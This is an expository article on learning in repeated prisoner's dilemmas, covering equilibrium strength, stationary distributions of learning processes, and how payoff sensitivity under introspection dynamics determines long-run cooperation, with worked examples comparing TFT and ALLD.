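# Long-run distributions of learning in repeated games: equilibrium strength, learning responsiveness and the persistence of cooperation

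## Repeated dilemmas, learning rules and stationary distributions

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, so each can respond to what the others did before. Game theorists have mostly studied such games by looking for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Learning theory starts with players who do not know an equilibrium in advance. They try something, observe their payoff and adjust, usually with some randomness. Such players may keep drifting from one equilibrium to another, so it is natural to measure the share of time they spend at each. In many models these shares settle into fixed proportions, called the stationary distribution of the learning process. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, where theorists ask how much of the time two adapting players cooperate.

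### The dilemma, once and repeated

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation gives the players more than taking turns exploiting each other. Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, use the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Defecting then earns a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players would get more from mutual cooperation.

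The donation game is a special case with only two parameters. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b > c > 0, and a defector pays and gives nothing. The payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

In a repeated game, a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures how much future payoffs count. A payoff one round away is worth δ times the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away δ² times, and so on. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − δ gives an average per round, which can be compared with the payoffs of a single round. δ can also be interpreted as the probability that the game continues after each round, as in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025). The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is ten when δ = 0.9.

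A strategy for a repeated game specifies what the player does next, or with what probability, after every history of play. The set of all such strategies is too large to work with, so much of the literature considers only memory-one strategies, which depend only on both players' actions in the previous round. Four probabilities of cooperating describe such a strategy, one for each possible outcome of that round. In the table, the first letter of each outcome is the player's own action and the second is the other player's. The entries for generous tit-for-tat are for the donation game and come from Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*.

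| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always defect |
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always cooperate |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copy the other player's last action |
| GTFT (generous tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 − c/b | 1 | 1 − c/b | As TFT, but sometimes forgive a defection |
| GRIM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperate until a defection occurs, then defect |
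| WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat the last action if it paid T or R, otherwise switch |

The sixteen strategies whose entries are all 0 or 1 are deterministic. TFT and GRIM players also need an opening move, which is to cooperate.

### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

Suppose both players use GRIM in the game with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cooperating for ever earns an average of 2. A player who defects at once gets 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, for an average of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. Defecting is therefore unprofitable when δ is at least 1/2. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which equals c/b in the donation game.

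GRIM is one instance of a much more general result, the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that they can reach by some pattern of play, and that gives everyone more than their minimax payoff, is the outcome of some equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold that player. In the prisoner's dilemma it is P, since anyone can defect and be sure of at least that. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the classical version in a few lines. Players follow the agreed pattern until someone deviates, and from then on they hold the deviator to the minimax payoff. If the future counts for enough, a single round's gain cannot make up for that loss. In the prisoner's dilemma the threat is also credible, because the punishment is mutual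 defection, and neither player gains by deviating from it alone.

The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but the same argument supports many other outcomes. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every δ. Patient players can also sustain a repeating, unequal pattern in which two rounds of mutual cooperation are followed by one round in which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. With the numbers above, player 1 averages about 2.33 and player 2 about 1.33, which player 2 accepts because permanent defection would give only 1.

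Shrinking the set of strategies reduces the number of equilibria but can still leave more than one. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) consider the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies and find three possible equilibria: both players using ALLD, both using GRIM, or both using WSLS. ALLD is always an equilibrium, but whether the other two are depends on the payoffs and on δ.

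An equilibrium describes what happens once everyone expects the same thing. Learning models try to explain how players come to expect it, which the definition of equilibrium does not. Fudenberg and Levine argue that how players reach an equilibrium may give clues about which of several they reach. They add that an equilibrium can last a long time and still give way to another.

### From a learning rule to a Markov chain

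A learning rule maps a player's experience to the strategy the player uses next. In fictitious play, one of the oldest examples, each player counts how often the other has taken each action, treats the counts as a forecast and picks the best reply to it. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) describe a game in which two players earn 1 each if their actions differ and nothing if they match. With certain starting counts, both players choose A, then both choose B, and they continue alternating together forever. Each player chooses A half the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, but they earn nothing in every round, while at that equilibrium each would earn 1/2 on average. A long-run distribution therefore has to track both players jointly, because their separate action frequencies don't show how often their actions match.

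Other rules use less of the past. Under introspection dynamics, the rule in Schmid and colleagues' model, one randomly chosen player at a time considers a randomly drawn alternative strategy. The player compares the payoffs of the current and alternative strategies against the other player's present strategy, and is more likely to switch the better the alternative does. The probability of each possible next step therefore depends only on the current pair of strategies, which makes the process a Markov chain with the strategy pairs as its states.

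In Q-learning, a program keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, each player has eight estimates and takes the action with the higher estimate in each situation. Two programs can follow the same strategy even though a small change in the estimates would make one switch and not the other. Meylahn and Schäfer point out that the process is therefore Markov in the estimates together with the last outcome, but not in the 256 pairs of strategies that an observer sees.

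### A two-state example

Take a chain with two states. In each step it leaves state 1 with probability 0.1 and state 2 with probability 0.3. Over a long run it must leave state 1 as often as it enters it, so if x is the share of time in state 1,

0.1 × x = 0.3 × (1 − x),

which gives x = 0.75. The stationary distribution is 75% and 25%. One more step leaves it unchanged: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 is again 0.75. Visits to state 1 last ten steps on average and visits to state 2 last three and a third, and these lengths stand in the same ratio of three to one.

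If a chain starts in state 1, its probability of being in that state falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.84 and 0.804 over the first three steps, and each step closes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.75. If both leaving probabilities are divided by a hundred, the long-run shares stay at 75% and 25%, but each step closes only 0.4% of the remaining distance. The long-run shares therefore depend on the ratio of the leaving probabilities, and the speed at which the chain approaches them depends on how large those probabilities are.

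An observer can measure the occupation time of a state, which is the number of steps the process spends in that state during a run, divided by the length of the run. For a well-behaved chain, the occupation times approach the stationary distribution as the run gets longer.

### When the distribution is unique

If both leaving probabilities in the example are zero, the chain stays in whichever state it starts in, and every split between the two states is stationary. A finite chain has exactly one stationary distribution if it can get from any state to any other in some number of steps. Such a chain is called irreducible, and the share of time it spends in each state converges to the stationary distribution from every starting point. If the chain also has no fixed cycle, such as visiting a state only on even-numbered steps, then the probability of finding it in a given state at a particular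 late date also converges to the stationary value, wherever the chain started. A chain with both properties is called ergodic.

Without noise, the long-run outcome of learning tends to depend on the starting point in exactly the games where selection among equilibria matters. In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates alone does worse, so players who only switch to something better never leave it. The starting point then determines which strict equilibrium they get stuck in. Noise lets them leave. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993), players reply to partial records of past play and occasionally make mistakes. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) explains that this works because the process is irreducible and aperiodic as long as every combination of strategies has some chance of occurring by mistake.

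Even very rare mistakes can affect long-run play. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, found that ongoing random changes of strategy drastically reduce the set of equilibria that survive in the long run. The states that survive as the probability of these changes goes to zero are called stochastically stable. In simple coordination games, they are often the risk-dominant equilibria, which have the larger deviation loss (the payoff a player gives up by deviating unilaterally).

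Uniqueness is harder to establish when the states form a continuum, as a Q-learner's estimates do. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, for small enough step sizes, there is a unique recurrent set, a collection of strategy pairs to which the process keeps returning from any start. They conjecture that the occupation times converge to a unique distribution, and their simulations support this. For some parameter settings, however, runs from different starting points still had clearly different occupation times after 200 million rounds, so the starting point can matter for a very long time even if the conjecture is true.

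### The chain of actions and the chain of strategies

Markov chains enter this subject at two levels, and the labels CC, CD, DC and DD often serve for both, which invites confusion.

At the lower level, the players' strategies are fixed. Two memory-one players generate a Markov chain over outcomes, because the last outcome determines the probabilities of the next one. This chain can also have more than one stationary distribution. For example, two TFT players who make no errors cooperate forever from CC, defect forever from DD, and alternate between CD and DC from CD. If each player has a small probability of doing the opposite of what they intend, the chain can move between all these outcomes and has a single stationary distribution.

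The effect of errors differs sharply between strategies. If each player slips with probability 0.01 per round, two GRIM players leave mutual cooperation when at least one of them slips, which has probability 0.0199. From any other outcome both intend to defect, so they return only if both slip, which has probability 0.0001. By the rule of the two-state example, they spend 0.0001/0.02, or half a per cent of the time, in mutual cooperation. Two WSLS players recover quickly. After one slip, both see a mismatch, defect once and then go back to cooperating. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* gives the cooperation rate of each strategy against itself in the limit of rare errors as 1 for WSLS, 1/2 for TFT and 0 for GRIM.

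At the upper level, the players revise their strategies, and the states are pairs of strategies. Most models assume that this happens slowly. Sun and colleagues, for example, let a player revise only after the frequencies of actions under the current strategies have settled. The chain of actions then determines the payoffs, and the payoffs determine the transitions in the chain of strategies. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025), the players learn in a one-shot game, so a strategy is just C or D. The four states have the same labels as those in the chain of actions, but a move from CC to DC means that player 1 has revised a strategy. The two levels are less clearly separated for Q-learners, because they update an estimate after every round.

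A long-run cooperation rate depends on both levels. Suppose learning moves two players between a pair of WSLS strategies and a pair of ALLD strategies, with the leaving probabilities 0.1 and 0.3 from before. They use WSLS 75% of the time and, with rare errors, cooperate about 75% of the time. If TFT replaces WSLS and the leaving probabilities stay the same, the cooperation rate drops to 37.5%.

### Four parameters of responsiveness

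The leaving probabilities in the chain of strategies depend on the payoffs and on the learners' responsiveness, meaning how strongly and quickly they react to those payoffs. Four parameters describe responsiveness, though few learning rules use all four.

Payoff sensitivity, β, is how strongly payoff differences affect a player's choice. When β is zero, the player chooses each option with equal probability, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better option approaches one. Step size, α or η, is how far one observation or update moves a learner's estimates or strategy. For example, a Q-learner with α = 0.1 replaces a tenth of its old estimate with new evidence. The exploration rate, ε, is the probability that a player acts at random instead of taking the action it rates best. Memory length is how much past play a learner uses when it updates, such as the last few rounds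 or, in fictitious play, the full history.

For two of these, authors sometimes use the same name or symbol as for a closely related concept. A player can use a memory-one strategy and still draw on thousands of past rounds when deciding whether to replace it. An execution error changes a single action and is not part of how the player learns, whereas a Q-learner explores to find out what the other action would earn.

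## What makes an equilibrium strong or weak

How often a learning process leaves an equilibrium depends on both the equilibrium's strength and the learners' responsiveness. Game theorists describe strength by whether the equilibrium satisfies a concept such as Nash equilibrium or strict equilibrium, or they measure it, for example by the payoff a player would lose by switching strategies.

### TFT against ALLD

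Suppose the players can use only TFT or ALLD. Two TFT players cooperate in every round and earn b − c each. When a TFT player meets an ALLD player, the TFT player cooperates in the first round, at a cost of c, and both defect from then on. The first round has weight 1 − δ in the average, so the TFT player earns −c(1 − δ) and the ALLD player earns b(1 − δ). Two ALLD players earn nothing. The table gives the row player's average payoff per round.

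| | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | b − c | −c(1 − δ) |
| **ALLD** | b(1 − δ) | 0 |

When both players use TFT, a player who switches to ALLD gets b(1 − δ) instead of b − c, so the deviation loss is δb − c. When both use ALLD, a player who switches to TFT cooperates once and gets nothing in return, so the deviation loss is c(1 − δ).

Mutual ALLD is therefore an equilibrium at every δ, while mutual TFT is one only when δ is at least c/b. Cooperation has the larger deviation loss when δb − c exceeds c(1 − δ), that is, when δ is above 2c/(b + c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the two thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2. Between them, cooperation is the weaker equilibrium. At δ = 0.4, for example, a player loses 0.2 by deviating from cooperation and 0.6 by deviating from defection, even though mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 2 and mutual defection gives 0.

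### Approximate, Nash, subgame-perfect, strict and evolutionarily stable

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, so no deviation loss is negative. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, a player may be able to gain, but by no more than a small stated amount. At δ = 0.3, a player gains 0.1 by leaving mutual TFT, so mutual TFT is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.1. Now suppose two players know that their prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, will last exactly 100 rounds. In every Nash equilibrium of that game, the players defect throughout. Mutual GRIM is still an approximate equilibrium, because the most a player can gain by deviating is 1 in total, or 0.01 per round, by defecting only in the last round. The approximate concept rules out only large missed gains, but a learner with low payoff sensitivity would hardly react to a gain of 0.01.

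A strategy pair is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that never occur when both players follow their strategies. The Nash condition alone doesn't test what players would do after those histories, so it can allow threats that a player would not want to carry out. Subgame perfection rules out such threats. Two GRIM players form a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least c/b, because their threat of permanent defection is credible.

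Mutual TFT is subgame perfect only when δ equals c/b. Suppose player 2 defects once by accident. If player 1 retaliates as TFT requires, the two then take turns defecting, and player 1's discounted average payoff is (b − δc)/(1 + δ). If player 1 forgives, both go back to cooperating and player 1 averages b − c. Retaliating is at least as good as forgiving only if δ is at most c/b, but mutual TFT is a Nash equilibrium only if δ is at least c/b. At δ = 0.9 with b = 3 and c = 1, player 1 gets about 1.11 by retaliating and 2 by forgiving. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same sensitivity to the discount factor in all nontrivial equilibria of this reactive type, and thought this appeared to rule them out as reasonable solutions.

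An equilibrium is strict if every unilateral deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. Whether an equilibrium is strict depends on the strategies available. When players can choose only TFT or ALLD, mutual TFT is strict for any δ above c/b. It is no longer strict if they can also choose ALLC, because ALLC and TFT earn the same payoff against TFT. In the full repeated game with perfectly observed actions, no equilibrium is strict, because some histories never occur in equilibrium and a player can change their response to one of these without affecting their payoff.

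Evolutionary stability concerns a large population whose members meet in pairs. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, gives the standard definition, which goes back to Maynard Smith and Price. An evolutionarily stable strategy must be a best reply to itself. If another strategy does equally well against it, the original must earn more against the other strategy than that strategy earns against itself. A small group of newcomers playing the other strategy then does worse than everyone else and shrinks. If the original earns at least as much in this comparison, it is neutrally stable. TFT is only neutrally stable against ALLC, so a population can drift from one to the other.

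Every strict symmetric equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, every evolutionarily stable strategy is neutrally stable, and every neutrally stable strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. None of the converses holds. In the one-shot Hawk-Dove game, each player most wants the other to give way but would rather give way than fight. Its symmetric mixed equilibrium is evolutionarily stable but not strict, because both actions earn the same against it. Subgame perfection also implies Nash, but it neither implies strictness nor follows from it. Mutual GRIM can be subgame-perfect without being strict, and mutual TFT can be strict in the two-strategy game even though its punishment isn't credible in the full game.

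Heller notes that when players have distinct roles, an equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if and only if it is strict. Two fixed learners who each revise only their own strategy have distinct roles in this sense, so strictness is the relevant condition for them.

### Risk dominance, p-dominance and mistakes

Some strict equilibria are much harder to dislodge than others. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger deviation loss. Its strategy is a player's best choice if they think the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy. In an asymmetric game, the players' losses may differ, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses.

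p-dominance replaces the probability of one half with any probability p. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's part in it is a best reply whenever that player assigns at least probability p to the others playing theirs. The lower the smallest such p, the more doubt the equilibrium can withstand. For mutual TFT in the two-strategy game, the smallest p is

c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c)),

which is the deviation loss at mutual ALLD divided by the sum of the two losses. For mutual ALLD, it is one minus this number. The following values are for b = 3 and c = 1.

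| δ | Deviation loss at mutual TFT | Deviation loss at mutual ALLD | Smallest p for mutual TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In a population, the same number is a tipping point. If a larger share uses TFT, TFT earns more than ALLD and spreads; if a smaller share does, it declines. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kangas, 2023) studies how penalties and rewards move this point and finds sharply diminishing returns to punishing defectors. In the formula, a fine for defecting against a cooperator raises the deviation loss at mutual TFT but not at mutual ALLD, so each additional unit lowers the tipping point by less. At δ = 0.4, a fine of 1 lowers it from 75% to 43%, a fine of 2 lowers it to 30%, and a fine of 10 lowers it to about 9%.

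Strength can also mean the number of mistakes needed to escape an equilibrium. Suppose a player looks at ten past encounters and picks the best reply to them. At δ = 0.7, the player switches from defection to TFT after seeing three TFT players among the ten, but switches from TFT to defection only after seeing eight defectors. At δ = 0.4, these numbers are reversed. But if each of two learners simply replies to the other's current strategy, one mistake is enough to upset either equilibrium, so the number of mistakes doesn't distinguish cooperation from defection. If learners are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more, the size of the deviation loss can still distinguish the two, and the long-run shares depend on it.

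All these measures depend on the available strategies. At δ = 0.9, adding ALLC raises the smallest p for mutual TFT from 0.06 to 0.37. A player who thinks the other might cooperate unconditionally has a good reason to defect, which a player who expects only TFT or ALLD lacks.

The sucker's payoff S, earned by cooperating against a defector, also affects the strength of cooperation, though not whether it is an equilibrium. The equilibrium threshold for GRIM, which also applies to TFT against ALLD, is (T − R)/(T − P) and does not depend on S. Cooperation is risk-dominant against ALLD only when δ exceeds (T − R + P − S)/(T − S). When T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3. If S falls to −2, the first stays at 1/2 and the second rises to 4/5.

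Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, use such pairwise comparisons with permanent defection to measure how risky cooperation is. In an earlier discussion paper of the same title, they found a significant range of payoffs and discount factors in which defection strictly risk-dominates every cooperative equilibrium, not just TFT. They concluded that cooperation is often implausible even where it is an equilibrium.

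### What no-regret learning guarantees

An equilibrium's strength matters partly because the most general guarantee about learning in games is much too weak to ensure that players reach one particular equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more the best single strategy would have earned over all past rounds, given what the others did, than the player actually earned. A learning rule is called no-regret if the average regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run.

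When all players use no-regret rules, the frequencies with which they play each combination of strategies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over these combinations such that, if players follow combinations drawn from it, no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the others kept following the draws.

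In the TFT-against-ALLD game, this guarantee does not determine how much players cooperate. Suppose δ = 0.7, b = 3 and c = 1, and a fair coin decides whether both players use TFT or both use ALLD. Each earns 1 on average. A player who committed to TFT while the other followed the coin would earn 0.85, and one who committed to ALLD would earn 0.45, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The same holds for a coin with any bias, so the guarantee is compatible with any share of cooperation from zero to 100%.

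The result changes if the learners choose between C and D in each round and compute regret as though the other player's actions would have stayed the same. Each act of cooperation then adds c to the regret of not having always defected, so no-regret players can cooperate only rarely. This calculation leaves out how the other player would respond in later rounds, and cooperation in a repeated game depends on that response.

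Average play can also look better than the strategies behind it. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos) discusses a four-action game adapted from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk. Action A always earns 1/3 more than B, and C always earns 1/3 more than D. If the players choose B together half the time and D together the other half, they earn 2/3 each, while no fixed action would have earned more than 1/2 against the same opponent. Both players thus have negative regret even though they play only strictly dominated actions, because they gain more from coordinating than they lose by choosing those actions.

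### Where learning can settle

Sharper predictions are possible for particular families of learning rules. In regularised learning, each player scores every strategy by the total payoff it has earned or would have earned so far, and chooses higher-scoring strategies more often. In the best-known version, exponential weights, the probability of choosing a strategy is proportional to the exponential of its score. The regulariser is a penalty that stops the player from moving all probability to the leading strategy at once.

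A point is stable if learners who start close enough to it stay close, and attracting if learners who start nearby converge to it. Boone and Mertikopoulos describe a series of results showing that, under regularised learning, a single strategy profile is both stable and attracting if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. Near a strict equilibrium, every alternative earns less by at least some fixed amount, so its score keeps falling further behind. At a mixed equilibrium, the players are indifferent between several strategies, so no such gap opens up. In the example with TFT and ALLD, the mixed equilibrium is at the tipping point, and a small increase in the use of TFT makes TFT the better strategy for both players.

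Strict equilibria keep this advantage when players observe their payoffs with noise. Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, proved that strict equilibria remain stable and attracting however noisy the observations are. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, showed that under persistent noise every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, and that learning can converge only to pure Nash equilibria. But in older models, where random shocks affect the payoffs of a whole population instead of individual observations, the equilibria that remain stable may be the strict equilibria of a modified game.

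Whether players settle at a strict equilibrium or keep moving between equilibria depends on how they use past payoffs. Regularised learners add up all their past payoffs. Near a strict equilibrium, the leading strategy's advantage grows in proportion to time, while random errors in the totals largely cancel out. A player who compares only current payoffs, as under introspection dynamics, never builds up such an advantage and has some chance of leaving at every revision. Strictness therefore identifies where learning can settle, but for players who never settle, the length of each stay depends on the size of the deviation loss and on the learning rule.

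Some mixed equilibria can be learned under a weaker standard of stability. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) start from Hart and Mas-Colell's result that no learning process can converge stably to every Nash equilibrium if the players don't know each other's payoffs. They define a weaker condition, uniform stability, and prove that gradual, smoothed best-reply learning can approach an equilibrium that satisfies it locally. Such an equilibrium must also be collectively rational, meaning that no small joint change benefits everyone, setting aside the part of each payoff that the player cannot influence. The mix of TFT and ALLD fails this requirement because both players gain if both use TFT slightly more often. Strict equilibria don't have to meet it, and So and Ma give the prisoner's dilemma as the familiar case in which stable learning leads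 to an outcome that is bad for everyone.

### Stable sets of strategies

Many games have no strict equilibrium, and learning in them may circle among several strategies without converging. Boone and Mertikopoulos therefore ask which sets of strategies are stable and attracting. They take a subset of each player's strategies and consider every way of mixing within those subsets. The resulting set is closed under better replies if, whenever all players are in it, it also contains every strategy that would do at least as well for a player as their current one, so a player who leaves the set always gets a lower payoff. A single point with this property is a strict equilibrium.

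"The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games" studies sets of strategy profiles in which each player mixes over a given subset of their pure strategies. It proves that such a set is stable and attracting under a broad class of regularised learning rules if and only if it is closed under better replies, meaning that any player who deviates from it alone gets a lower payoff. The class includes rules for players who see only their own realised payoffs. Players using exponential weights approach a closed set at a geometric rate, and players using certain projection-based rules reach it in a finite number of steps. Every game has at least one minimal closed set, which contains no smaller closed set and no dominated strategies.

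The theorem provides a guarantee for cooperation when players choose between TFT and ALLD, but not when they can also choose ALLC. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a closed set containing mutual TFT must also contain ALLC, which does equally well against TFT. It must then contain ALLD, which does better against ALLC, so the set is the whole game. Mutual ALLD is closed on its own because the other two strategies do worse against ALLD than ALLD itself does. Defection is therefore the only outcome for which the theorem provides a guarantee in the three-strategy game, although learners who start near mutual TFT may still end up cooperating.

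Closure under better replies depends only on which strategies a player prefers, not on how strongly. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) shows that preferences are enough to determine stability for sets formed by restricting each player's strategies, as in Boone and Mertikopoulos's theorem, but not for arbitrary collections of strategy profiles. In one example, a game with three players and two actions each, no player can gain by deviating alone from a pure profile inside such a collection to one outside it, yet learning moves away from the region the collection spans. In another, four games share the same preferences and differ in only one payoff, but learning leads to different regions.

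Abbadi and colleagues use payoff sizes to restore stability. For any profile inside the collection and any profile outside it, they add up what each player would gain by moving alone to their part of the outside profile. If this sum is always negative, the region is stable and attracting for a large class of learning rules. At a single strict equilibrium, the sum is minus the total deviation loss of the players who move. Payoff sizes can therefore determine whether a region is stable, as well as how strong it is.

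### Cooperation under private observation

The classical folk theorem assumes that everyone sees what everyone else has done, but often they don't. Firms in a cartel, for example, may see only their own sales, which are an imperfect sign of whether a competitor has secretly cut prices. Each firm then has private information, and a firm that sees low sales can't be sure whether the others expect it to retaliate.

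Economists extended the folk theorem to such cases largely through belief-free equilibria, in which each player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the other player has privately observed. Players therefore don't need to work out what the other believes. A noisy version of generous tit-for-tat is an example. Let b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and let each player misread the other's action 5% of the time. Each player always cooperates after apparent cooperation, and cooperates with probability 0.59 after apparent defection. Cooperating costs a player 1 now and raises the chance that the other cooperates in the next round by 0.37. The discounted value of that increase is 0.9 × 3 × 0.37, which is also 1. The player is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, and the pair cooperates about 97% of the time.

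This indifference makes the equilibrium extremely weak. An ALLD player earns as much against these cooperators as the cooperators earn against each other, so the deviation loss is zero. Two ALLD players get zero when they meet, whereas a cooperator who meets an ALLD player keeps cooperating in about 61% of rounds and loses 0.61 per round. A small group of defectors therefore does better than the rest of the population, and nothing pushes the population back to the equilibrium.

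Heller proved that the problem is general. In any belief-free equilibrium, the set of optimal actions in a given period does not depend on past play. Newcomers can therefore ignore the past and play an equilibrium of the one-shot game restricted to those actions. They do as well as the original players against the original players, and at least as well as them against other newcomers. So a belief-free equilibrium can be evolutionarily stable only if it is trivial, meaning that the players play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every period, regardless of history. Under mild conditions on the payoffs and signals, non-trivial belief-free equilibria are not even neutrally stable.

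These tests may be too demanding, since the only equilibrium of some versions of rock-paper-scissors fails them even though it describes average behaviour well. Heller therefore proposes a much milder test, which an equilibrium fails only if there is a sequence of strategies, each able to take over from the one before, that ends in an evolutionarily stable strategy. Every non-trivial belief-free equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma fails this test too. ALLD can directly invade most of those in the literature, as well as a well-known alternative construction by Bhaskar and Obara in which players do need to form beliefs about each other.

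The folk theorem for private observation remains true as a statement about which equilibria exist, but it loses much of its value as a prediction because populations that experiment would abandon the cooperative equilibria used to prove it. Cooperation can be stable if the players' signals are sufficiently correlated, so that both tend to see the same thing, or if the players can tell each other what they saw. When signals are independent given the players' actions and the players cannot communicate, all the constructions Heller reviewed in 2017 left defection as the only weakly stable outcome. It was still an open question whether a new construction could make cooperation stable in that case. The answer matters for antitrust law because, if none can, firms whose signals are only weakly correlated would need to talk to each other to collude.

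## Payoff sensitivity and the exact long-run distribution

Under a learning rule called introspection dynamics, the deviation losses and the learners' payoff sensitivity β are enough to calculate exactly how much time two players spend at each equilibrium. The simplest version of the formula applies to symmetric games in which both players have the same β and choose between two strategies, such as TFT and ALLD.

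### How a player revises

Under introspection dynamics, one randomly chosen player at a time compares a random alternative with their current strategy. The gain is what the alternative would earn against the other player's present strategy minus the current payoff, and it can be negative. The player switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × gain)),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A gain of zero leads to a switch half the time, as does any gain when β is zero.

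With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.6, a player loses 0.8 by leaving mutual TFT and 0.4 by leaving mutual ALLD. If β = 5, a player revising at mutual TFT switches to ALLD with probability 1/(1 + exp(4)), or 1.8%, and a player revising at mutual ALLD switches to TFT with probability 11.9%. When the players' strategies differ, a revising ALLD player adopts TFT with probability 98.2% and a revising TFT player adopts ALLD with probability 88.1%, so a mismatch rarely lasts more than one step.

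The rule requires players to know a lot in a repeated game. Payoffs are averages over the whole game, so a player has to know how a strategy they are not using would do against the other player over many rounds.

### Deriving the formula

Let K be the deviation loss at mutual TFT and L the deviation loss at mutual ALLD. When player 1 revises at mutual TFT, she switches to ALLD with probability 1/(1 + exp(βK)). When she revises at the resulting mismatch, she switches back with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βK)), which is exp(βK) times as large. Moves in the two directions therefore cancel out if the process spends exp(βK) times as long at mutual TFT as at this mismatch. By the same argument, moves between mutual ALLD and a mismatch cancel out if the process spends exp(βL) times as long at mutual ALLD as at the mismatch.

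A distribution that balances the moves between every pair of states in this way satisfies detailed balance. It is stationary because each state gains as much probability as it loses. Setting the weight of each mismatch to 1 determines the other weights.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | TFT | exp(βK) |
| TFT | ALLD | 1 |
| ALLD | TFT | 1 |
| ALLD | ALLD | exp(βL) |

The long-run share of each state is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights. Couto and colleagues state this result for every symmetric two-player, two-strategy game, including games in which one of the losses is negative, meaning that a player gains by leaving the matched outcome. That outcome then has a weight below 1.

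### Sensitivity favours the stronger equilibrium

The next table applies the formula to TFT against ALLD, again with b = 3 and c = 1. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is the weaker equilibrium because a player loses only 0.2 by deviating from it, compared with 0.6 by deviating from defection.

| δ | β | Mutual TFT | Mismatched | Mutual ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 38.9% | 35.0% | 26.1% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 85.3% | 3.1% | 11.5% |
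| 0.6 | 10 | 98.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 24.2% | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 11.0% | 8.1% | 81.0% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 97.7% |

Mutual TFT is a strict equilibrium in all six rows, and both players always prefer it to mutual ALLD. Yet the more sensitive learners cooperate almost all the time at δ = 0.6 and almost never at δ = 0.4. The ratio of time at mutual TFT to time at mutual ALLD is exp(β(K − L)), so a higher β increases the stronger equilibrium's advantage. With β = 10, a difference of 0.4 between the losses gives odds of about 55 to one, in favour of cooperation at δ = 0.6 and of defection at δ = 0.4.

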